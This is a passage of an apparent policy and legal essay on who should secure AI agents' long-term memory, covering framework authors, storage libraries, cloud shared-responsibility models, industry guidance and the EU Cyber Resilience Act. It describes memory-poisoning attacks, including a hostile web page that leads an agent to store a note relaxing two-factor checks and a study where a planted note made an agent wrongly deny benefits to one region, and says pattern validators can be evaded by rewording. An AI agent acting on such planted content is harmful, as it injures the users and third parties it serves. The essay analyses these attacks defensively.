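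With a small model, Qwen-2.5 3B, the agent wrongly refused every eligible Region B applicant after the note arrived. The region's wrongful denial rate was 88.9%, and average accuracy over three runs fell from 90.8% to 55.8%, a drop that would be hard to overlook. With GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent also refused all the targeted applicants but made fewer mistakes elsewhere, and accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5%.

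In a separate test with five eligibility conditions and 80 claims, an office that watched only its overall accuracy could more easily have missed the harm. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell from 100% to 92.5%, while wrongful denials in Region B rose from 0% to 75%. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90%, while wrongful denials rose from 25% to 87.5%. The regional rates are probably based on about eight eligible applicants, though, so the exact percentages mean little.

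As a remedy, the researchers wrote a validator that inspects each entry before LangChain saves it. In the simple test, no targeted decision was wrong with the validator on, and the check took a fraction of a millisecond. Under the five-condition policy, the validator removed the effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-4o-mini still got about a sixth of the targeted decisions wrong.

Hossain and colleagues also offer a theorem that no single poisoning step can cause a lasting violation if a framework checks every action against policy and validates every memory write. The proof assumes that the validator rejects every hostile entry, leaving memory unchanged (m_{t+1} = m_t). But hostile entries are hard to recognise. Their validator matches text patterns, and they admit that a reworded attack could evade it. Hermes also relies on threat patterns in a guard it applies to skills, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353*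 (2026) records an injection flaw in that guard.

The validator needed no change to LangChain, so in principle any operator could add one. That weakens the claim that only the framework's authors can act, but it supports the argument that they could save operators work, since one team could write and maintain the check for everybody.

### What a storage library can know

The validator's rules also show why a framework author and the maintainer of a storage library cannot have the same responsibilities. Each entry arrives with a label that gives its source as the agent, external, or unknown. The validator rejects external entries that match known ways of overriding a policy or whose input is not in a structured data format. It checks all other entries only for rules that deny a service to a particular group.

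The hire firm's note would probably have passed. The agent wrote the sentence about two-factor checks itself, so a simple labelling scheme would mark it as the agent's own, and the sentence denies nothing to any group. To catch it, the software would have to record that the agent had just read a stranger's web page and attach that record to the note. Only the framework can do this, because it assembled the context from which the model wrote.

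A vector database receives a passage, a list of numbers and whatever details the framework attaches. "The user prefers to skip two-factor checks" produces the same numbers whether the employee said it or a thief planted it. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) similarly distinguishes structural integrity, which software can verify, from semantic safety, which depends on the content's meaning. Its design leaves semantic safety to the model's side of the system. Nobody has yet tested that design in a prototype, but the distinction helps to divide the work.

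| Task | Framework author | Maintainer of a storage library |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of an entry | Record it and carry it over to summaries and skills | Provide a field for it and preserve it through updates and copies |
| Decision to save | Set rules for what the agent may save, and ask the user about risky entries | None |
| Access | Pass on the identity of the user and the agent | Enforce the separation between users that the documentation promises |
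| Alteration | Send changes through one checked path | Detect damage and refuse unauthorised changes |
| Removal | Find what the agent derived from a bad entry | Delete what the framework specifies, including index copies |
| Truth of an entry | Reduce the risk; no guarantee | None |

If a library offers a field for a memory's source and the framework leaves it blank, the framework's authors are at fault. The library's maintainers are at fault if the framework fills in the field but the library loses it when merging two entries. Rosenzweig similarly thinks it would be unjust to hold internet providers liable for attacks without giving them the authority to intervene. A library maintainer has no authority over what an agent saves to memory.

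According to Palo Alto Networks, in January 2026 OpenClaw stored web content, user commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Because the software did not record which was which, no setting would have let an operator tell them apart. The project itself therefore had to do the later work of marking where memories came from.

### Who does the work and who pays

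Volunteers may reasonably object that someone has to write the protection, test it against new attacks and answer complaints when it blocks a legitimate note. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reported from an industry retreat in June 2026 that open source was suffering from "structural exhaustion". That was the attendees' opinion, but the pressure on maintainers is older than AI agents. The legal scholar Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, cites a developer who was sent more than 100 questions by a games company that wanted to use his free software.

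Sharma uses the cheapest-preventer argument but reaches a different answer from Rosenzweig's. For open-source code, Sharma says the cheapest preventer is the company that builds the code into a commercial product. That company is the first business to handle the code, it alone controls how it enters the product, and it has the staff to check the code. A volunteer cannot see who uses the software. Sharma also does not expect the average end user, such as a small cupcake shop, to provide protection. The hire firm is much more like the cupcake shop than a software company.

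The US cybersecurity strategy of March 2023 took a similar position. Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy* quotes it as placing responsibility on those most able to prevent harm, not on end users or the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) took this to mean that technology companies would be held responsible for failures in the open-source code they use, although vetting every component would be difficult for them.

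This reasoning doesn't cover the hire firm's case. The firm installed the agent directly from the project, so no software company checked it first. If the project's authors are volunteers, nobody in the chain fits Sharma's description of the party who should pay. Other companies still profit from the agent, such as the one that sells the firm access to a language model and any host that charges to run the agent, and they could fund the protective work without taking over the project.

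Voluntary funding has fallen short so far. Sharma reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, estimated that its security plan would cost $147.9 million over two years, and that its donors had not pledged enough. Companies that give nothing benefit equally, so each can wait for another to act. Sharma concludes that the other beneficiaries must be made to contribute. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises the work of some legal scholars who expect that companies would also design safer agents if courts held them liable for the harm.

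The objection that maintainers lack capacity is weaker for companies such as OpenAI, LangChain and Nous Research, which have paid staff. It is reasonable to expect them to maintain protective defaults and respond to reports of flaws. GitLab notes that Nous Research did not respond to early contact about the skills guard. It is fairer to ask a volunteer project to be honest about what it does not protect, use a cautious setting where one already exists, and be willing to accept a well-made component from someone else.

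### The cost of strict defaults

Strict checks make an agent's memory less useful. The validator built by Hossain and colleagues rejects any external input that is not in a structured format, which suits benefit claims but would exclude nearly every customer e-mail at the hire firm. It also drops rejected entries without notice, so the employee would not learn why the agent kept forgetting a customer's delivery address. Hossain and colleagues report how accurately the agent decided claims with the validator on, but not how many useful entries the validator would reject in ordinary office work.

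A framework can avoid much of this by requiring the user's approval only for entries that would be dangerous if false. It could save a delivery address immediately but ask before saving any note that relaxes a security check, changes payment details or alters a procedure. The user would then see few requests and have more reason to read them. But the framework would need a model or a set of patterns to sort the notes, and some dangerous ones would look harmless.

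Operators also differ so much that a single default may suit none of them. The developer with invented data wants no interruptions, while a hospital would want more protection than any general setting provides. But an overly strict default is easier to correct, because a developer will notice it within the hour and can turn it off, whereas a firm may not notice that its default is too lax until it has lost an account. This favours setting the default for the operator who knows least. CISA adds that a product should make customers acutely aware of the added risk when they depart from a safe setting. That only works if customers can understand the settings, and Eykholt and colleagues criticise OpenClaw's permission lists as too complicated.

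### Copies that drop the protection

An open-source licence lets anyone copy an agent's code, remove the approval step and publish the result as a faster agent, and the original author cannot prevent this. Palo Alto Networks counted more than 11,500 copies of OpenClaw, known as forks, within about a week of it becoming popular. Many forks never diverge from the original, so the count does not show how many people removed the approval step.

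A framework's original author does not owe protection to people who install someone else's altered version. Whoever removes the check has taken over the decision about what the agent remembers, and should take on the framework author's duty too. Forks also give the original author more reason to take care. Eykholt and colleagues observe that companies often base proprietary agents on influential open-source projects or fork them directly. Those products would inherit a safe write path unless someone deliberately removed it. They also inherit unsafe ones, and their users may never learn where the code came from.

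## The view that responsibility is shared by layer

Someone who publishes an altered copy of an agent takes on the duties that come with the part they changed. A third view applies this reasoning to everyone involved, so each party is responsible for securing the layer it controls, and no single party is responsible for the agent's memory as a whole. The idea comes from cloud computing, where providers and customers have divided responsibility for security since at least 2016.

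### The division in cloud computing

Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, protects the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its services (security "of" the cloud), while customers secure what they put there (security "in" the cloud).

The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server from AWS has to update its operating system, maintain its applications and configure its firewall. If the customer rents a managed database instead, AWS also runs the operating system and the database platform, and the customer manages the data, encryption options and permissions. Both parties have to do some tasks, such as patching, which AWS does for its infrastructure and customers do for their own systems. Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the devices that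 connect to the service), whatever the service.

Contracts support this division. Service agreements govern the use of AWS, according to Salesforce's *Learn About the Shared Responsibility Model*, a training module produced with AWS. Customers can use these agreements to hold AWS to its promises, and AWS can rely on them when a customer caused the problem.

Customers also pay the provider, which gives it the money and a reason to keep its side secure. Outside auditors regularly test AWS's side, according to its *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, and customers can use AWS's compliance documents in their own checks.

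The boundary is stable because it depends on what each party can control. A customer cannot alter the physical machine that runs its virtual server, and AWS does not decide which of the customer's employees get a login. The boundary moves when a customer switches to another kind of service, but the customer can find out the new boundary beforehand. By 2016, Microsoft had published a paper describing where its security controls ended and its customers' began.

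A clear division of responsibility does not ensure that everyone does their part. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) gives the example of Deep Root Analytics, which exposed 198 million American voter records in 2017 through a misconfigured AWS storage area. AWS had supplied encryption and access controls, but the company had not turned them on.

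### A paid memory service

AWS divides responsibility by layer for AgentCore Memory, a service that stores what customers' agents remember. AWS secures the infrastructure and makes customers responsible for preventing memory poisoning. Microsoft similarly takes on model hosting and platform-level safeguards for its AI services but leaves customers to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

AWS advises customers to meet this duty by partitioning the memory by user and session, logging access to it, and setting alarms for attempts to read across partitions or for an agent that writes unusually often. It also describes an advanced set-up in which every write passes through the same validation, including writes based on tool outputs or messages from other agents.

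A provider can also take over some of the customer's work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026), customers can now put a gateway in front of the memory to check who is calling and limit each user to their own entries. They no longer have to build these controls into their own application, but they still have to set the policies the gateway enforces.

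The comparison with open-source agents is weakest where AWS refers to "the customer". AWS's customer typically both builds and runs the application, so a duty assigned to the customer has one owner. With an open-source agent, the framework's authors and the hire firm share that role. Under AWS's rule, the storage provider does not have to prevent memory poisoning, but the rule does not determine whether the framework's authors or the hire firm should.

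### The Forum's five parties

In its brief of 3 June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility and proposes that guidance for each party should cover the layers that party directly controls. It distinguishes five parties:

- Developers can anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess the general risks and help with safeguards further along the chain. The Forum adds that they have "ongoing work to do" on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning.
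- Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can draw on established measures such as sandboxing, minimal access rights, monitoring, and checks on inputs and outputs. They can also keep audit logs for investigating incidents, "where appropriate".
- Tooling and harness providers supply tools or harnesses that developers and deployers can integrate into their systems.
- Third parties, such as shops and websites that the agent visits, may be able to detect what the agent has authority to do.
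- Users choose what to use the agent for, and grant or withdraw its permissions.

The hire firm is both a deployer and a user. The developers of its agent's framework are harness providers, a group the Forum defines but assigns no duties. Yet elsewhere in the brief, the Forum explains that the harness manages memory and the saving of state, and calls it a "natural control point" for monitoring, logging and enforcement. If duties follow control, as the Forum proposes, harness providers should have most of the duties that concern memory.

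The word "developers" may fill part of the gap. The Forum first uses it for those who build "the agent or its underlying system", which would include framework authors. A few lines later, it describes developers as responsible for the underlying models. If the term covers only companies that train models, the work on memory poisoning falls to companies that cannot open the hire firm's notes file or change the code that writes to it. The Forum lists harness providers separately, which suggests that it intends this narrower meaning.

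Three months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had written to a US government centre for AI standards. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) listed unsafe configuration among four main security concerns and warned that the harness presents risks that traditional methods were not designed to address. It recommended research and guidance in five areas, including access to tools and resistance to prompt injection, but not memory.

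### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as four layers. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, and the tools are the services it can use, such as e-mail. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic warns that an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

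Anthropic asks its customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, and says that security depends on choices by every party. It does not say who is responsible for any layer or discuss stored memory.

Pik nevertheless reads Anthropic's page as giving the provider ownership of the model and the deploying organisation ownership of the other three layers. This goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. On Pik's reading, the hire firm would own the harness, including a write path that it did not build and probably cannot change. The company that published Pik's post sells products for securing those three layers, so it benefits if organisations accept ownership of them.

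Anthropic's page also leaves unclear who owns the harness. It emphasises instructions and guardrails, which an operator can write, but a month earlier the company had described the harness as the software around the model, which framework authors write. A duty assigned to "the harness layer" would therefore have two possible owners, as it would under the United Nations University's wider definition.

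The earlier description comes from Anthropic's (2026) submission to NIST, the US standards institute, which does discuss memory. The company points out that an agent can corrupt its own memory without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as fact. Checks on incoming text offer little help when the agent acts on a false entry, because they ran long before.

Anthropic gives model developers the task of making models more robust to such attacks, and lists sandboxing, minimal access rights, monitoring, input and output checks and audit logs as practices for deployers. The Forum's June list for deployers was almost the same, and parts of its text on memory follow Anthropic's wording closely, so the two documents are weak evidence of an independent consensus. Anthropic's passage covers only model developers and deployers, and the Forum may have added harness providers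 without working out what to ask of them.

Anthropic also advises organisations that build their own agent workflows to stop the memory of one session from contaminating another or leaking into it. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out long-term memory. Anthropic does not say who must decide which entries may pass from one session to the next.

### Guidance from six cyber agencies

Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. They describe the part on designing an agent as most relevant to developers, the part on development to developers and vendors, and the parts on deployment and operation to vendors and operators.

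The agencies divide responsibility most clearly for logging. Developers and vendors should build in comprehensive logging by default. Vendors and operators should then keep the logs and monitor the agent's behaviour, including its interactions with memory. They should also deny the agent write access to its logs and require human approval for any request to delete them.

Responsibility for access control is divided similarly. Developers should give each agent its own verifiable identity and limit its permissions, while vendors and operators should isolate agents from one another and minimize their privileges. The agencies refer readers to OWASP, a software security non-profit, for technical detail on threats.

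The guidance is less specific about what an agent stores. The agencies warn that content from memory gives attackers more openings, and they want agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is. They do not say who should decide what an agent may save, but they recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. If this were applied to memory, someone would have had to decide in advance whether the hire firm's agent could save a rule about two-factor checks without approval. But the agencies' examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and saving a one-line note looks harmless in comparison.

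The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Resetting customers' logins is hardly such a task, so the hire firm had gone against this advice before the false note existed.

None of the agencies mentions open-source maintainers when describing its audience. The word "developers" ordinarily covers people who write frameworks, but the maintainers of a storage library appear only indirectly, as suppliers of components that somebody else should check.

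### Who has which memory duty

The table compares what each body asks for and combines Anthropic's two texts. "In part" means at least one body assigns a related task that does not cover the whole duty.

| Memory duty | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may be written | Nobody; developers work on memory poisoning in general | Nobody; model developers work on robustness in general | Nobody; developers and vendors validate inputs in general | No |
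| Recording provenance | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody; developers and vendors make agents show the sources of their answers | No |
| Isolating users | Deployers, through general limits on access | Organisations that build agent workflows, but between sessions | Vendors and operators, but between agents | In part |
| Patching the store | Nobody | Nobody | Developers and vendors check that components are up to date | In part |
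| Keeping logs | Deployers, where appropriate | Deployers | Developers and vendors build logging in; vendors and operators keep the logs | Yes |
| Cleaning up | Nobody | Nobody | Developers and vendors provide rollback; vendors and operators plan for recovery | In part |

Nobody is responsible for deciding what an agent may write to memory or for recording where an entry came from. These duties would have mattered most at the hire firm before the loss. All three bodies assign logging, but a log mainly helps after something has gone wrong.

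The partial assignments also leave practical gaps. A host could isolate its agents from one another, as the agencies recommend, and still let one agent mix the memories of several customers. A developer can check that a storage library is up to date, but an update helps only if a maintainer has written the fix. Rolling the hire firm's agent back three weeks would remove the false note but also delete every useful note saved since.

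None of the three bodies set out to list memory duties, and the Forum calls its overview preliminary, so the blanks do not show that anyone rejected these duties. But a framework author who followed all three documents could still ship an agent that saves a stranger's words as the user's preference.

### Shared duties without a contract

A critic can object that when strangers share responsibility, soon no one takes it. The conditions that support dividing responsibility in cloud computing are mostly absent here. The hire firm doesn't pay the framework's authors or have a service agreement with them, and their licence disclaims liability. Statutes may impose duties where no contract exists, but they would not apply to every volunteer.

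The boundary between layers also shifts over time. Anthropic explains in its submission that many protective behaviours start in the harness and later become part of the model's training. It thinks where a control sits matters less than the resulting behaviour. This is sensible engineering, but it becomes harder to say who failed when a protection is missing. OpenClaw's maintainers also revised their account of the trust boundary several times in the first half of 2026.

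Auditors would also have few tests to rely on. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no rigorous standard for comparing agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the companies' own tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. If a framework's developers claimed to have secured its memory, an operator would have no accepted test for checking the claim.

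Under these conditions, each party can reasonably expect another to act. The model's developer may expect the framework to label text from outside, the framework's developers may expect the operator to restrict the agent's accounts, and the operator may assume that popular software is safe. Pik claims, without giving figures, that most maintainers of tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services, do not believe they owe security to the organisations that use them. Anthropic offers a plausible reason for such attitudes, which is that the open tool ecosystem currently rewards releasing quickly and connecting widely.

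Chu's survey, which treats memory as one of seven layers, also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If the theorem holds, such gaps are more serious, because one party's controls would not reveal attacks on a layer that another party has neglected. The theorem assumes that the layers are cleanly separate, and it covers only detection. A control at one layer can still limit the damage from an attack on another. At the hire firm, a stricter account system would have prevented the loss without detecting the false note.

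### Named duties as a norm

Defenders of the layered view can reply that people often meet duties that no contract imposes, if everyone knows whose duty it is. OpenClaw offers some evidence for this. No customer contract required its maintainers to repair the guard on protected settings, but they repaired it because they had already said that the model must not get past it. They have made no similar commitment about memory files.

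This comparison comes from a single project, and settings are easier to protect than notes. But it suggests how a norm could work without a contract. Once a project accepts a named duty, an outsider can report a breach and other users can judge how the project responds.

Such a norm should work better for framework authors and library maintainers than for operators, because anyone with the skill can read open-source code and see whether it records the origin of a memory, while outsiders can't see whether an employee of the hire firm reviews the notes file. Whether the firm carries out its duties therefore depends more on its own interest in avoiding a loss.

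Organisations that influence many projects could strengthen the norm. Anthropic maintains a reviewed directory of connectors, which link its models to outside services, and advises users to try any others in a sandbox first. Before offering a framework to customers, a host could likewise ask its maintainers to publish who decides what is written to memory and who records provenance.

Anthropic has also asked NIST to set out what "secure by default" means for tool developers and what users may expect. There appears to be demand for such guidance. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters responding to NIST wanted the government to offer implementation guidance and promote standards. A list naming one party for each memory duty would be a modest addition to that work.

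Another possibility is to write the duties into the software. In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) observe that the rules governing an agent's authority and memory are often scattered across prompts, code, settings and logs. They propose a way of programming in which an agent's code declares what the agent may do, which resources it may use and when a person must approve. A small trusted program then checks each action against those declarations. An operator could read the declarations to learn where the boundary lies. The checks control access to memory but do not establish whether an entry is true, and their guarantees hold only if the declared rules are correct.

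Anthropic compares norms of this kind to the habit of not putting a credit card number in an e-mail, which people took years to learn, and hopes the field can learn faster with agents. Even an established norm would not compensate the hire firm for its loss or keep a volunteer working. If the only maintainer of a storage library leaves, its users will still need security fixes, and no contract obliges anyone to write them.

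## What the law requires of suppliers and operators

A statute can impose duties on people who have no contract with each other. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, imposes them on businesses that supply software in the EU. The other three views of who must secure an agent's memory are based on who controls the machine, the code or a particular layer. Under the Act, responsibility depends mainly on whether a party supplies the agent commercially.

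Manufacturers have had to report attacks under the Act since 11 September 2026, and most of its other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The rules cover software and connected devices in general, so applying them to agent memory takes some interpretation.

### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The Act covers products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network, which includes any agent that reads web pages or e-mail. Its heaviest duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A manufacturer that gives its product away is covered only if it does so in the course of a commercial activity.

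An open-source software steward gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial activities and ensures its viability, but is not its manufacturer. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, rather than an individual, and has lighter duties than a manufacturer.

Contributors, who write code for a project that others are responsible for, have no duties under the Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarises the official guidance as placing responsibility on whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. The European Commission added in its draft of March 2026 that technical permission to change the code is not enough to make someone responsible. Someone who wrote an agent's entire memory module could therefore have no duties under the Act if other people decide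 what goes into each release.

A website that only hosts open-source software does not count as supplying it. This exemption probably covers many public registries from which agents download skills, although a registry that supplied skills commercially could have a distributor's duties. If an individual uploads a harmful skill to a free registry, the skill may have no regulated supplier.

### When a free agent counts as commercial

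The Commission adopted its guidance on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). But the national authorities that will enforce the Act are likely to consult the guidance to keep their interpretations consistent (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

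The table adapts examples from the March draft to an open-source agent. Orrick and the trade magazine Open Source For You report that the adopted version has the same main tests.

| How the publisher supplies the agent | Commercial supply? |
|---|---|
| Free download with a link for voluntary donations | No |
| Source code for everyone, but ready-to-run releases and guaranteed security fixes only for donors | Yes |
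| Free download, with optional paid training or help with installation | No |
| Paid edition that includes technical support | Usually |
| Free agent through which the publisher sells other services | Yes |
| Free agent whose users must let the publisher process their data for advertising | Yes |
| Free agent with a feature that a company paid the developer to add for everyone | No |

Under the Commission's draft, an individual who sells software and support together does not become a manufacturer if the price covers only actual costs, including reasonable living expenses. A donation link does not make a project commercial either, even if donations exceed the project's costs.

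In one of the draft's examples, the Commission treats a free VPN application as commercial because its users can pay the publisher for extra servers. Agents need a language model, and by the same reasoning, a company that gives away an agent and sells access to its own models through it would probably be a manufacturer.

The guidance treats free and paid versions as separate products even when their code is almost identical. A company that offers both is the manufacturer of the paid version and may be the steward of the free one, as OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* also explains. If an individual offers both, the free version falls outside the Act. Two operators could therefore have the same flaw in the code that writes to their agents' memory, but only the one who paid would have a product for which a manufacturer is responsible under the Act.

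A publisher's duties therefore depend partly on its legal form. Nous Research is a company, so it could be the steward of Hermes where it supplies the agent without monetising it, and would be the manufacturer of any version it monetises. A foundation or company that publishes OpenClaw without monetising it could also be a steward, but an individual who does so has no duties.

### Hosted agents and online memory

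A company can also run an agent on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users receive and run themselves, but usually not software that runs remotely. A business that sells an agent as a download would therefore have a manufacturer's duties, but usually wouldn't have them if it offered the same agent as an online service. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, but a small host might fall outside both laws.

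An installed agent may still store its memory on a remote service. The Act counts such a service as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If an agent cannot remember anything without its manufacturer's memory service, the manufacturer would have to secure that service as well as the program.

A cloud service that someone else developed independently does not become part of the product. If the hire firm stored its agent's memories in such a service, the manufacturer's duties for the agent would not extend to the service. Dividing responsibility by who designed the storage is sensible for most software. But a false note is equally harmful wherever it is stored, and it will usually have been saved by the agent's own code.

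### An individual publishes the agent

If a single developer publishes the hire firm's agent, controls its releases and accepts donations, that developer has no duties under the Act. Under the Commission's draft, this holds even if companies build the software into their own products and donate to keep it maintained. The developer does not have to assess the risk of memory poisoning, publish updates or report the firm's loss, but can report it voluntarily.

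The EU chose this rule to encourage open-source development by individuals, researchers, non-profit organisations and small businesses. It avoids imposing obligations that a volunteer could not meet. But it leaves a gap for operators like the hire firm, which have no manufacturer between them and the developer.

A voluntary scheme could narrow the gap. The Act allows, but does not oblige, the Commission to set up programmes in which open-source projects obtain a security attestation, a formal statement that the software meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Users, public bodies and companies that integrate the software could start or finance the process, so the developer would not have to pay. If an attestation covered the write path, a small firm could look for it before installing an agent.

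The same commercial test applies to altered copies. A business that substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the altered version. If it removed the approval step for new memories and sold the result, it could not pass responsibility back to the original author. An individual who published the same altered copy for free would remain outside the Act.

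### A foundation supports the agent

Now suppose a non-profit foundation takes over the project, employs two developers and runs its servers. If the foundation uses all its earnings after costs for non-profit purposes, its software does not count as commercial, even if the software brings in money. The foundation would be the agent's steward if the agent is intended for commercial activities. The Act's examples of such activities are integration into commercial services and into products that make money, so there is some doubt about whether an agent that people install only for their own use would qualify.

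The European Commission summarises the steward's duties under Article 24 as adopting a cybersecurity policy, cooperating with the authorities and reporting certain attacks. The policy must cover how the project documents, addresses and remedies vulnerabilities, and must encourage developers to share any they find (European Union, 2024).

A steward does not have to show that the software meets the Act's security requirements. The foundation could therefore adopt a thorough vulnerability policy that, like OpenClaw's, treats most poisoned memories as out of scope. An authority that objected would have to argue that the policy fails to encourage secure development, which would be harder than pointing to a missing safeguard.

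How much a steward must report depends on the help it gives. The Commission's draft distinguishes three kinds of support:

- A foundation that only manages a project's brand, events or donations has no mandatory reports to make, but should pass on what it learns about an exploited vulnerability to the maintainers.
- One that runs the project's technical infrastructure must report severe incidents there that affect the software's security.
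- One that also supplies engineers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities that it becomes aware of.

The hypothetical foundation employs developers and runs servers, so it would have both reporting duties. It would not be fined for neglecting them, because Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement. Under the Act's preamble, member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards either. A steward's duties therefore resemble the named duties a project might accept voluntarily, except that an authority can ask the steward to cooperate.

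It is also unclear how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the Commission did not clearly exempt organisations whose support is only incidental. A hosting company might hesitate to lend an agent project server space if doing so could make it a steward.

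### A company sells a packaged version

A company that sells the agent under its own name is a manufacturer under the Act. From 11 December 2027, it may supply the agent only if the agent meets the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements. It must first assess the risks, taking into account the agent's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, the environment it will run in and the assets that need protection. It must keep this assessment up to date.

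This risk assessment would almost certainly have to cover memory poisoning. A company that sells an agent to read e-mail from strangers and store what matters can foresee that some strangers will write messages to influence what it stores. Orrick reports that manufacturers may not dismiss a risk because they have a high tolerance for it or because the remedy is expensive. Some risk may remain, but if the available measures cannot address it adequately, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

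Since no filter recognises every false memory, that last point could require the company to hold notes about security checks for approval, or to prevent the agent from resetting a login on the basis of a note. The law would then require something close to what supporters of secure defaults want, but only for agents supplied commercially.

The company also could not reduce its duties by adopting OpenClaw's definition of a vulnerability. The Act defines the term as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and it makes no exception for attacks that consist only of prompt injection. The company might reply that the susceptibility belongs to the language model and not to its product. That reply would be stronger if the buyer connected another company's model than if the company included the model in its product, because a manufacturer must also handle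 vulnerabilities in integrated components.

Under Article 6, a product has to meet the requirements provided that its user installs and maintains it properly, applies the necessary security updates, and uses it as intended or under foreseeable conditions. An operator who refused updates for a year could not blame the manufacturer for a flaw that one of those updates had fixed. Leaving the settings at their defaults is different, because the manufacturer can easily foresee that a ten-person firm will do so. The manufacturer must also supply clear instructions for secure use, but instructions alone would not meet the design requirements.

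Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. Both periods are long for a field in which OpenClaw is less than a year old.

The Act treats an update as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. One example in the preamble is a new input element that needs proper validation. Adding long-term memory to an agent that previously kept nothing between sessions would probably qualify, since a web page read in one session could then influence later ones. The company would then have to assess the product again before supplying it.

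The Act lets companies release unfinished software for testing, but only for a limited period and with a visible notice that it does not comply. So a company could not avoid these duties by keeping its agent in testing for years.

By late July 2026, the EU had not yet formally listed any harmonised standard under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, so companies preparing for 2027 still lack a detailed benchmark for compliance. Once the EU lists one, a product made to that standard can be presumed to comply. The maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's guide. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product.

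### Code that the company did not write

A company selling an agent has usually written only part of it. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to carry out due diligence checks so that third-party components do not compromise the product. This applies even to free components whose authors have no duties under the Act. The company is responsible for the finished product, but not for each component's separate compliance.

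The preamble lists several checks a manufacturer can make. It can see whether a component carries the CE marking, which indicates that the component's maker declares it compliant. It can also review the component's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run further tests. How much the manufacturer must do depends on the risk the component presents.

Some of these checks would be misleading for an agent's memory. A free component from a volunteer has no CE marking. A search of vulnerability databases may find nothing about poisoned memories if the maintainers reject such reports as out of scope. An empty record would then reflect how the project defines a vulnerability, not whether its write path is safe. The company would learn more by testing whether a hostile web page can make the agent save a false preference.

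If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the component's maker or maintainer and to fix the vulnerability in its own product. If it develops a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the final guidance lets companies use established disclosure channels for this instead of a prescribed procedure.

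This duty could bring paid security work to volunteer projects. Suppose the company fixes a flaw in the framework by writing code that keeps a web page's address attached to every note derived from that page. It would have to offer the code to the framework's maintainers, and if they accepted it, the hire firm would benefit without buying anything. The maintainers are not obliged to accept it. They may reject the change as too complicated or because they regard the existing behaviour as intended, and the company would then have to maintain its own altered version.

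### Reporting an attack through memory

Article 14 already requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. Jones Day notes that the duty covers products already on the market before December 2027. A company that sells a packaged agent today must therefore make these reports, although the Act's design requirements do not yet apply.

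The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification.

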